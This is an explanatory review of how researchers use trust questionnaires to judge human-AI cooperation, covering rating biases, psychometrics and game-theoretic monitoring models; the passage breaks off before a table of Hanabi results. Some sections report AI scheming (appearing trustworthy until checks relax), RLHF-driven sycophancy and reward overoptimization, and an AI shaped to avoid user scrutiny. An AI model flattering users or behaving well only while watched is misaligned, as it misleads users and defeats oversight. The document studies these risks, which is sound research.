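# Trust as a measure of progress in human-AI cooperation, and the bias of self-reports

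## Why trust ratings are used to judge cooperation between people and AI

To tell whether people and AI systems are cooperating well, researchers can look at the result of the shared task, such as a score, an error rate or a completion time. They can also ask the participants questions, most often about how much they trust the AI.

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers on people who make decisions with help from AI. In one of the experiments, a person and an AI program played a word-guessing game as a team, with one giving hints and the other guessing the word. The experimenters recorded how often the teams won and how long they took. They also quizzed the players on the AI and asked how much they trusted it. Anyone with the game log could check the win rate, but the trust ratings came only from the players, and nobody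 else can check them.

### What the terms mean

Cooperation here means that a person and an AI system work towards a shared goal and depend on each other to reach it. Schelble (2025), in *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams*, defines a human-AI team more strictly, requiring the AI to have its own role and significant agency. Interdependence is the degree to which one partner's actions make the other's possible. It is high in the word game, where the guesser can do nothing without a hint, and low when a radiologist reads a scan and then glances at a program's opinion. Much of the research on trust concerns people who take advice in this second way, so it applies only partly to closer teamwork.

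An objective score, such as games won or minutes taken, measures the result without relying on anyone's opinion. A self-report is any measure based on what participants say about their own attitudes, experience or performance. A player's guess at how many rounds the team won is therefore a self-report, even though it concerns the score. The quality of the cooperation is harder to measure, so researchers can use either an objective score or a self-report as a proxy, meaning a quantity they measure in its place.

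The usual definition of trust comes from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that only 22 defined trust, and ten of those used Lee and See's definition. The paper illustrates the definition with a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient is vulnerable because the treatment may fail or do harm, and trusts the doctor if they still expect it to go well. If the illness were mild and the treatment harmless, "confidence" would be the better word.

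Trusting someone is also separate from acting on that trust. The patient may trust the doctor but be unable to pay, or may have doubts but take the treatment because there is no other. With an AI, the act is reliance, which means accepting its advice or leaving a task to it, whatever the person says about trust. A clerk who follows a program's recommendations because the office requires it relies on the program but may not trust it at all. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong.

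Trustworthiness is the property of an AI system that would justify trusting it, which means that the system is competent, dependable and safe for the purpose. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people have to infer this property from what they see, and can underestimate or overestimate it. A doctor may doubt a diagnostic program with an excellent test record if they have never seen the record, and people may think an unreliable chatbot is dependable because it is fluent.

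Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Suppose a program reads adult scans very well and children's scans badly. A doctor with calibrated trust expects good results on adult scans and checks the program's reading of every child's scan. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. People who trust a system too much use it where it performs badly, and people who trust it too little don't use it where it would help.

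Comprehensibility is how well a person can tell what an AI intends (its legibility) and foresee what it will do (its predictability). A player of the word game may see why the AI guessed "river" after the hint "bank", and may expect it to make the same guess next time. Researchers can test predictability without asking people for their opinions. In thirteen of the studies that Lai and colleagues list, participants had to predict the AI's output on new cases. Such tests are useful because people sometimes believe they understand a model better than they do.

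Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers reject the idea of trusting a machine. These philosophers hold that real trust requires a partner with motives, such as good will, and that people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. If so, people who fill in a trust questionnaire about an AI are rating something that does not exist. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they are right to. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but odd to say "I trust the moon". That is probably enough for measurement, since a rating records an attitude, which is real even if it rests on a mistake about machines.

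### How often researchers use each measure

In industries where failures can be fatal, researchers evaluate AI systems mainly by asking users about them. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) searched for studies in which intended users tried out an AI system, in fields such as healthcare, construction and nuclear energy. Only 13 of 481 search results qualified. Ten used mainly subjective measures: what users thought of the system, whether they trusted it and how hard they felt they were working. Three used objective measures, namely completion time, eye movements and the variation in time between heartbeats.

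The studies do lean towards subjective measures, but the count may exaggerate this. The search only returned articles containing "safety", "safe" or "trust", which favours studies of trust. Bach and colleagues also classed one study of radiologists as subjective, although it reported their sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy cases they classified correctly), which most researchers would call objective measures. With only 13 articles, reclassifying one noticeably changes the balance.

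Studies that measure trust usually do so with questionnaires. In their review, Vereschak and colleagues found 66 papers that measured trust quantitatively. Of these, 56 used questionnaires and 25 used records of behaviour, such as how often participants followed the AI's advice, so at least 15 used both. The review included only papers that reported results on trust, so these figures don't show how many studies leave trust unmeasured.

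When tasks have right answers, researchers measure performance more often than trust. The summary tables of Lai and colleagues list 27 studies that measured accuracy or error, 17 that measured time taken, and 15 that used self-reported trust. Trust is still the most common self-report, followed by self-rated understanding with nine studies. The tables also suggest that researchers judge decisions by their results, but judge what the AI is like to work with largely by asking people. For satisfaction with the system, Lai and colleagues found only one study with an objective measure, the time people chose to spend with it.

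Many experiments collect both subjective and objective measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. The review included only studies with objective measures, and 20 of the 22 also used subjective ones.

Researchers usually judge cooperation by subjective measures in human factors and human-computer interaction, the fields that study how people use machines, but not in AI research as a whole. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can, so a score exists before any person joins the game. Papers on AI teammates mostly report that score. Many AI papers involve no human participants, which Lai and colleagues give as a reason for searching outside large AI conferences such as NeurIPS.

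Even within those fields, "trust" can refer to different things. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work in full. "Trust" could mean one person's reliance on an AI, confidence among human colleagues, or confidence in the institution that runs the system, so a trust rating means little unless the paper states who was trusting whom. Studies also used the language of teams or collaboration for different arrangements, including 14 of 27 studies of one person with one AI and 20 of 23 studies of groups of human peers.

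### Why researchers ask the people

Many tasks that people and AI do together have no agreed score. In one study that Bach and colleagues reviewed, researchers observed a social robot with older patients and healthcare staff in Japan. No score would settle whether those encounters went well. Tielman and colleagues mention a researcher who uses a language model to generate hypotheses. It may take years to establish how good the hypotheses are, but the researcher can report the same day whether the exchange was useful.

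Where a score exists, it measures the team's result and does not show what each member contributed. Suppose a person answers 100 questions alone and gets 80 right. With an AI's advice, the person corrects ten mistakes but also changes ten right answers to wrong ones. The score is still 80, so the AI appears to have made no difference. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Min Hun Lee, 2026) proposes separating the two effects by recording the person's answer before and after the advice, and by comparing the team with the person alone and the AI alone. This method suits tasks made up of separate decisions. It is much harder to apply to a game in which every move depends on the partner's last one, because there may be no solo answer to compare with.

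A capable person can also make up for a weak partner. A player in the word game who notices that the AI knows few words can pick simpler hints, so the win rate may hold steady even though the player does most of the adapting. With a beginner, the same AI could score lower. Testing each AI with many different people would reveal this, but it is expensive. Asking the player for a trust rating costs less and is sometimes adequate.

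Trust ratings are convenient, which matters more than researchers tend to acknowledge. Vereschak and colleagues note in their review that questionnaires are quick to set up and gather more data in less time than interviews or observation, and that participants may find it easier to be frank on a screen than with an interviewer. Some researchers have tried to measure trust through heartbeat or skin conductance instead, but the reviewed papers found no relationship between either measure and trust.

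There is also a principled reason to use trust ratings. Tielman and colleagues wrote their paper after three workshops in 2023 and 2024 that brought together psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. They report that most studies of trust in human-AI teams are experiments, and that most of these use questionnaires, often alongside some measure of behaviour. They defend the use of questionnaires by arguing that a measure should match the definition of what it measures. Researchers who define trust as an attitude have to ask people about it, because if they measure only behaviour, they are measuring something else.

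### Why they ask about trust

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed questionnaires on how cooperative an AI partner seems and how far the pair feels like a team. These questions come closer to cooperation itself than questions about trust do. Trust has the advantage that researchers can ask about it after almost any task, from driving to diagnosis to a card game. The common measures of reliance suit fewer tasks. Tielman and colleagues point out that counting how often a person agrees with the AI, or switches to its choice, works only where there is a single choice to make and a clear right answer.

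Trust in Lee and See's sense requires that the person has something to lose. A participant who plays a laboratory game with nothing at stake may therefore give a trust rating without having been in a position to trust. Tielman and colleagues suggest adding a small risk, such as losing points for a wrong decision. But losing points may not make participants feel vulnerable, and many of the trust ratings in this literature may likewise come from people who did not feel vulnerable.

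Trust can also affect whether people use a system at all, and an AI partner that would raise every score is no help if its users switch it off. Bach and colleagues suggest that so many of their studies relied on subjective measures because these help to show whether users will accept a system and what would change their minds. In one of those studies, operators controlling a swarm of drones rated physical controls as more mentally demanding than digital ones, although their heartbeats showed no extra load. A designer who looked only at the heartbeats might keep the physical controls and later find that operators avoid them. However, people's attitudes to a system do not always match their use of it. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it.

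One argument for using trust ratings is that they can reveal problems that don't affect the score. A player may win despite finding the partner's moves baffling or having to work around them throughout the game. In experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams scored about the same with two AI partners that people trusted very differently. Ratings can also reflect objections unrelated to performance, which a measure of efficiency would miss. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than human soldiers but which people distrust largely because they see them as less moral.

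Some researchers question using trust ratings to find such problems. Min Hun Lee agrees that people can score well despite bad habits, such as copying the AI's answers without understanding when it fails. But he would look for these habits in logs of what people accept, change and override, because he considers reported trust a poor guide to reliance. Raees and Papangelis also want objective measures of whether people follow the AI at the right moments. The case for such measures is strong for advice tasks, because the logs contain the errors that matter. It is weaker for games with no right answer at each move, where a log may show nothing wrong even when people find their AI teammate baffling.

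A low trust rating also shows that something bothers the person without identifying the cause, which may be the AI's competence, its opacity, the reputation of the company that built it, or the wording and timing of the question. A higher rating is not an improvement in itself, either. Tielman and colleagues reject the aim of raising trust without limit, since people who trust a bad system too much will follow it when it is wrong. They argue that researchers need to compare the person's trust with the AI's trustworthiness, but admit that nobody has a settled way to do it. An accuracy of 90 per cent and an average answer of five on a seven-point scale have no common unit, and they ask whether it makes sense to compare such numbers at all.

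## Theory: when a trust rating can stand in for cooperation

A trust rating can stand in for cooperation only if better cooperation reliably produces higher ratings. A small model shows how this can fail. Suppose that people's average rating of an AI partner, T, depends on how much the AI contributes to the shared task (C), on how comprehensible it is (U), and on a bias (B), which covers everything else that moves the answers, such as the wording of the question or the reputation of the developer. Here is an invented example, with C and U on scales from 0 to 10:

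T = 0.5C + 0.3U + B

System X cooperates well but is hard to understand, with C = 8 and U = 2. System Y cooperates less well but is easy to understand, with C = 6 and U = 7. X's trust rating is 4 + 0.6 + B = 4.6 + B, and Y's is 3 + 2.1 + B = 5.1 + B. People trust the worse cooperator more, even though the bias is the same for both systems and everyone answered honestly. With these weights, the trust ranking reverses the cooperation ranking whenever Y's lead in comprehensibility is more than five-thirds of its deficit in cooperation.

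The weights are made up, but comprehensibility does enter into real ratings. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) point out in *Trust Us* that many questionnaires mix questions about the attitude itself with statements such as "I understand what the algorithm should do". An average of the answers to such a questionnaire includes U by design.

Whether this is a fault depends on what comprehensibility does for the team. If it helps people coordinate with the AI, C already includes the benefit, and the rating counts it twice. But comprehensibility may only matter later, when the AI makes a mistake and the person has to notice it. In that case, the rating includes useful information that C doesn't yet reflect.

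### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers who compare two systems are interested in the difference between their ratings:

difference in T = 0.5 × (difference in C) + 0.3 × (difference in U) + (difference in B)

If the same people rate both systems in one session with the same questions, most of the bias cancels, because a generous rater scores both systems too high. Ratings can therefore rank systems correctly even when trust is badly calibrated, for example when people trust every system two points too much. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely people's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. People with poor resolution give very different systems nearly the same rating, so even a small bias that doesn't cancel can reverse the order.

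A bias that affects only one system does not cancel. If a scandal at the developer lowers X's rating by a point, the comparison is wrong by a point however many people take part. The systems also have to be equally comprehensible, or researchers have to measure comprehensibility separately. In the example, they could test how well people predict each system's moves, subtract 0.3U and recover the right order, 4 to 3, but they would first have to estimate the coefficient of 0.3.

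The weights may also differ between systems. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in five categories of AI, but predicted it better for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for robots and chatbots. Trust ratings of a self-driving car and a chatbot may therefore combine different things.

Comparisons between populations raise the same problem. One review that Everett and colleagues describe put average trust in AI at about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Malaysians may trust AI more, or they may use the scale differently. To check, statisticians test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works the same way in each group. They compare each question's loading (how much the answer rises as trust rises) and its intercept (the expected answer at a fixed baseline level of trust). When *Revisiting Trust in the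 Era of Generative AI* (2025) tested a new trust questionnaire across nationalities, the loadings matched but some of the intercepts did not. People with the same level of trust could therefore answer differently depending on their nationality, so the raw national averages are not safe to compare.

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed measuring such differences directly. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people described in short sketches called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same sketches, so if respondents in one country rate the fictional people lower, their standards are probably stricter, and researchers can correct for this.

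Trends in trust ratings over several years are especially unreliable, because AI systems and people's expectations change together. Suppose that C rises from 6 to 8 over three years, which adds one point to T. If people also come to expect more from any AI and give ratings one point lower as a result, the average rating stays flat and the survey shows no progress. If expectations rise faster than quality, ratings fall while the systems improve. To detect rising standards, researchers could adapt the vignette method and show each year's participants the same recording of an AI partner. If ratings of the recording fell, that would show that standards had risen. The correction would be rough, since watching a partner is different from depending on one.

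### What a weak correlation means

Ratings do not have to track quality perfectly to be useful, but a weak correlation is less help than it sounds. Assume that ratings and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and pick two systems at random. The higher-rated one is the better one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula has a geometric derivation. The difference between the two systems' quality and the difference between their ratings, taken in the same order, also have correlation r. After rescaling, these differences behave like the position of a random point in a round cloud, measured along two directions at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. They have opposite signs when the point lands in one of two wedges, each θ wide, which happens with probability θ/π. They therefore have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is another form of the formula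 above.

If trust ratings correlate with cooperation at r = 0.35, the higher-rated of two systems is the better one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Researchers need a correlation of about 0.71 to be right three times out of four, and 0.95 to be right nine times out of ten. A large gap between the ratings helps a little. When r = 0.35, a gap of two standard deviations raises the figure to about 70 per cent.

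Whether r describes single ratings or averages also matters. Suppose that single ratings correlate with quality at 0.35 and that the rest of their variation is noise specific to each rater. Averaging 100 raters then lifts the correlation to about 0.97, and the higher-rated of two systems is the better one 92 per cent of the time. But if all raters share half of the remaining variation, because a system is confusing or its maker is famous, the correlation only reaches about 0.47, since adding raters doesn't reduce the shared part.

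### Trust as less checking

In this model, cooperation is one source of trust. Many economists have instead measured trust by cooperation itself, usually with the Trust Game. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), for example, participants received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. The number of points sent was the behavioural measure of trust. But participants also learned that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. Someone who thought it was very good at this had good reason to send nothing, so sending few points does not necessarily indicate doubt about the AI's competence.

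Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that such measures confuse trust with one of its effects. If sending money counts as both trust and cooperation, no experiment can show whether trust increases cooperation. They propose instead to define trust as checking less often what a partner is doing. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, explored this idea in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the newer paper extends it to a family of games.

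In each game two players meet repeatedly, and in every round each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player receives 1 per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns more than 1, and cooperating with a defector earns less than 0. In the Stag Hunt, a coordination game, mutual cooperation is the best result for both players, but cooperating alone still earns less than 0. In the Snowdrift game, exploiting a cooperator earns the most, but cooperating alone is still better than mutual defection.

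Most models of repeated games assume that players learn their partner's last move for free. Perret and colleagues charge a monitoring cost for it, on the grounds that a buyer, for instance, needs time to find out whether goods are genuine. Five strategies compete:

| Strategy | What the player does | When the player pays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
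| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner has a good enough record, then simply cooperates; returns to tit-for-tat for good if a check reveals a defection | Every round at first, then occasionally |
| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until the partner should have come to trust it, then always defects | Only until it starts defecting |

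In the main version, a game lasts 50 rounds on average, and each check reduces the checking player's payoff by 0.25. Once the trusting player has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it checks in a quarter of rounds. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 per round after subtracting their checks, while two trusting players each earn about 0.93. However, the trusting player is vulnerable to trust-based defection, which it takes about four rounds on average to discover.

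Perret and colleagues then model how strategies evolve in a population of 100 and calculate the share of time that each strategy dominates. In the model, players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try something new.

When checking on a partner lowers a player's payoff, trust raises cooperation in games where the temptation to defect is strong, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust adds little cooperation in the Stag Hunt, although trusting players are common there too. Once cooperation is common in that game, players who always cooperate do well without checking.

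The second result is that trust increases cooperation even in the Stag Hunt if players sometimes defect by accident. One slip can set off a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players, whereas a trusting player often misses the slip and keeps cooperating. This benefit persists at error rates of up to 10 per cent.

The effect of trust on cooperation depends on the players' incentives. When Perret and colleagues cut the chance of a check from 25 to 4 per cent in games with errors, cooperation rose in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even a perfect measure of trust would therefore not reliably show how much players cooperate.

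Trust-based defection also shows a limit of any rating based on past experience. A player using this strategy behaves exactly like a trustworthy partner until it defects, so a rating taken just before then would be high. Perret and colleagues compare the strategy to scheming, in which an AI system seems to share its developers' goals until they stop watching closely.

Perret and colleagues want researchers to measure how often people pay to check an AI. For example, a participant could take product advice from a shopping chatbot and pay a small fee to find out whether each recommendation is correct. Experimenters would vary the chatbot's accuracy or reputation. They cite an experiment in which people playing the Trust Game with one another checked less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds, much as the trusting strategy does.

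A count of checks is hard to interpret on its own. In the model, players who always defect never check, and a person who has given up on an AI may not check either. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) partly addresses this problem with a survival game played by teams of language models. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin, and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, to separate trust in a partner from general caution. With a reliable teammate, four of six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash only fell from 6.2 to 5.7.

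Chen argues that a behavioural measure of trust should depend on the partner's history, be specific to that partner, involve giving up something of value, and not reflect the checker's own ability to do the task. The last condition is hard to meet with people, who may skip a check because they already know the answer. Experimenters also cannot erase a participant's memory, but they could use a comparison group that meets a new partner in every game.

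### The case for treating trust as an attitude

Lee and See have a good argument against defining trust by what people do. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can also affect behaviour, so a tired clerk may stop checking a program's output without trusting it any more than before.

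Perret and colleagues reply that nobody can directly inspect attitudes in a person or a language model, while anyone can count checks and use the same count for both. This helps researchers compare people with machines, but it doesn't show that the count measures what people mean when they say they trust something.

Wisniewski and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two views. They treat trust, understood as an attitude, as one input to a decision. People weigh it against perceived risk, meaning what they expect to gain or lose by doing without the AI. A driver may honestly say that she trusts her navigation system and still take her usual route because she expects it to get her to work on time. A small change in what she expects from the system or from her usual route can change her decision while her rating stays the same. In a 1994 experiment that fits this account, information about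 an expert system helped users judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024).

People can also report high trust and still want to check. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly computer science students, judged an AI's answers to questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said how they would use the AI on a similar task. In 79 per cent of the cases where trust was in the top two of five levels, they still chose to verify the AI's work or do without the AI. Participants were only stating their intentions, and checking took no time or effort, so the figure may overstate how much they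 would check in practice. The ratings were still informative, because participants were much more likely to choose to hand over more of the task when their trust was above their own average.

The two measures could move in opposite directions. An AI that is easier to understand is usually easier to check, and in Perret and colleagues' model, easy checking favours tit-for-tat over trust. Making an AI more comprehensible might therefore raise its trust rating and also lead people to check it more. Neither measure captures cooperation directly, but measuring the attitude is better for studying how people experience an AI partner, and counting checks is better for studying how much supervision the partner requires.

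### When ratings decide which systems survive

So far the ratings have only described the systems. If developers use the ratings to choose or train systems, the ratings also affect what gets built. In the invented model, a developer can gain a rating point by adding two points of C or one point of B. If a friendlier voice costs less to build than a better partner, a developer who is rewarded for ratings will choose the voice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

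The mildest form of Goodhart's law can occur without bad intentions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it regressional Goodhart and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is rarely the best. Likewise, the highest-rated AI probably ranks first partly because of luck or bias. If ratings correlate with quality at r = 0.35, the top-rated of 100 systems should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in its rating, but only about 0.9 in quality. Choosing by ratings still helps, but the gain in quality is only about a third of what choosing by true quality would give.

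*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that stricter selection on a measure can do harm if the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme often enough. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the measure loses its value slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme gaps are more common, as in a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top candidates. In such cases, the paper advises against selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent, even when the overall correlation is 0.99. Trust questionnaires have a maximum score, which rules out extreme ratings, but a highly rated system can still do extreme harm.

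Experimental evidence suggests that regressional Goodhart is only part of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied AI systems trained to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. As training pushed the model's score up, the true quality of the answers sometimes stopped rising. If the score were just true quality plus well-behaved noise, quality would have kept rising, only more slowly than the score.

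Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, when this training is weak, the change in how often any behaviour occurs is roughly the strength of the training multiplied by the covariance between that behaviour and the reward in the original model. So if answers with a certain feature tend to score higher, the trained model will produce more of them, whether or not the feature is useful.

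To see how fast this can happen, suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, that flattery adds 0.4 to the reward, and that nothing else affects the reward. The share of flattering answers rises to 60 per cent at training strength 1 and to 88 per cent at strength 5. These numbers are invented, but *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) did find that people reported more trust in a flattering assistant. Shapira and colleagues studied preferences between answers, not trust questionnaires, but their theorem holds for any numerical reward, so it would also cover trust ratings. The theorem also implies that training on ratings would increase comprehensibility and real helpfulness, as long as raters reward them.

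Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that stops agreement with users' false beliefs from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. To use it, developers need to know which behaviour to penalise, but the bias in a trust rating has many possible sources, some of which may be unknown.

Measuring trust by how rarely users check an AI's answers, instead of asking for ratings, would not remove the problem. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company whose AI is less reliable on some topic than its advertising suggests, and which wants to hide this from users. A more reliable AI has better evidence, so it gives answers further from what users expected. If users check every answer equally often, the company therefore does best by making its AI exaggerate. But if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often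 than unsurprising ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. It does this only to avoid scrutiny of answers that are likely to be wrong. A company judged by how rarely users check its AI would have an even more direct reason to avoid surprising them.

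## Questionnaire studies: how trust is scored and which biases enter

A trust rating usually comes from a scale, a set of statements about one attitude. Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement, for example from 1 to 7. Psychologists call such statements Likert items, after Rensis Likert, who introduced the format in 1932. Researchers average the answers so that chance errors, such as those from misreading a word, partly cancel.

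### How researchers build and check a scale

Ideally, researchers start by defining the attitude they want to measure and write more statements than they need. They try these out on a sample of people and use factor analysis to estimate how many underlying attitudes (factors) would explain why some answers rise and fall together. If one factor is enough, they can reasonably average all the answers into one score. If people who call a system reliable are just as likely as others to call it deceptive, the statements probably measure two things and need two scores. Researchers also drop statements whose answers correlate only weakly with the rest.

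The next check is internal consistency, or how well the answers agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between the answers to any two of them. With an average correlation of 0.5, twelve statements give an alpha of 0.92 and three give 0.75. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 good and values above 0.9 excellent.

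Consistent answers can still be biased, and a bias can even raise alpha. Suppose each answer on a 12-item scale is the sum of the person's trust, with a variance of 1, and random error, with a variance of 2. Any two answers then correlate at 1/3, and alpha is 0.86. Now suppose people also differ in how readily they agree with any statement, and this tendency is unrelated to their trust and adds a variance of 1 to every answer. The correlation rises to 1/2, and alpha rises to 0.92. The scale's reliability would now usually be rated excellent instead of good, but the share of the variation in people's average scores that comes from trust has fallen from 86 to 46 per cent.

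Researchers need to test validity, or whether the scale measures what it is supposed to. They can check whether scores differ between good and bad systems, whether scores correlate with related attitudes (convergent validity), and whether the scale measures something distinct from other attitudes (discriminant validity). A more demanding test is whether scores predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how people behave.

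Self-reports can be very inaccurate. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which a total of 2,765 people rated their own knowledge of AI and also took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055. With a correlation that low, if two people are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher test score about 52 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. The three studies came from one research programme, and one of them reported inconsistent statistics, but none found a correlation above 0.21. No test can prove people wrong about their own trust, because trust is an attitude, but trust questionnaires often also ask about understanding, which people can overestimate.

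### The Trust in Automation scale

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust scale. Respondents rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will do harm. The other seven are positive, for example that the system is dependable. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the first five, so that 1 becomes 7 and 2 becomes 6, and then average all 12.

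Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, judged that the scale's development met only 6 of 13 guidelines. The original paper did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. During development, participants had judged single words, and the paper did not explain how these became statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. One statement, "I am familiar with the system", is a questionable sign of trust, since people can become familiar with a system that keeps breaking down.

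McGrath and colleagues (2025) reported many of the missing tests in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In each of two studies, 270 people in the United States read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The system performed well or badly in the first study, and acted with high or low integrity in the second. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions, and alpha was 0.94.

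Participants also said whether they would follow the system's recommendations. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions. In the first study, trust was the only significant predictor once it was added to the model, which also included age, a general tendency to trust machines and the version that people had read.

These are good results, but the tests were easy. The good and bad versions differed a lot, so the studies provide little evidence on whether the scale can separate two fairly good systems. The questions about intentions followed the trust questions directly and had a similar format, so some of the correlation may reflect people's wish to be consistent. No participant used an AI system, and McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

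McGrath and colleagues also made a short form for experiments that measure trust repeatedly. It consists of three statements: that the respondent is confident in the AI, that the AI is reliable, and that the respondent can trust it. In new samples of 182 and 180 people, the short form predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. The three statements had been chosen partly for their correlation with intentions, which makes this result less surprising. Alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the answers, so the three statements are close to paraphrases of one another. The short form also leaves out all five expressions of distrust.

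Leaving them out matters if distrust is more than a lack of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car. In the untrustworthy versions, the chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as whether 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, although it did not meet one of the study's standards for a good fit. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors.

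Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them. A low combined score could come from someone who has seen a chatbot fail or from someone who knows nothing about it. With separate scores, the person who knows nothing about the chatbot would score low on both. Someone who has seen it write good poems and give bad references could score high on both.

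The two factors may also be a product of the wording, as both research groups acknowledge. Suppose distrust is the exact opposite of trust, so that the two scores should correlate at −1. If a tendency to agree with any statement raises both scores, and its variance is a fifth of that of the attitude, the correlation weakens to (−1 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.2) = −0.67, which can make one attitude look like two.

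Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are also associated with different emotions. Positive feelings correlated moderately with trust but only weakly, and negatively, with distrust. However, people rated their feelings on a numerical scale similar to those for trust and distrust, so a general tendency to choose high numbers would also produce this pattern. Scoring trust and distrust separately is still safer, because researchers can combine the scores later but cannot split a published average.

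The order of the statements might also matter. Five statements of distrust in a row could put people on their guard, or seem so exaggerated that people reject them and defend the system. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, tested whether the scale itself could bias answers and found a skew towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. Researchers can shuffle the statements for each respondent, which turns any effect of order into random noise. But shuffling doesn't remove any bias caused by the wording, and it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

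### Scales for cooperation itself

Attig and colleagues tested their two scales for cooperation on 409 people in three studies. They derived the Perceived Cooperativity Scale from a list of eight qualities that make a good partner in a joint activity, such as showing one's intentions, knowing one's limits and responding to guidance. Its statements begin "I had the feeling that", because respondents have to infer most of these qualities. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the respondent's own contribution and the partner's contribution. Both scales use answers from 1 to 6 and have a version for human partners.

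In the first study, 94 students played the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. Each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Piers follows rules derived from human play, while Rainbow learned by playing with the rule-based agent. The average ratings were as follows:

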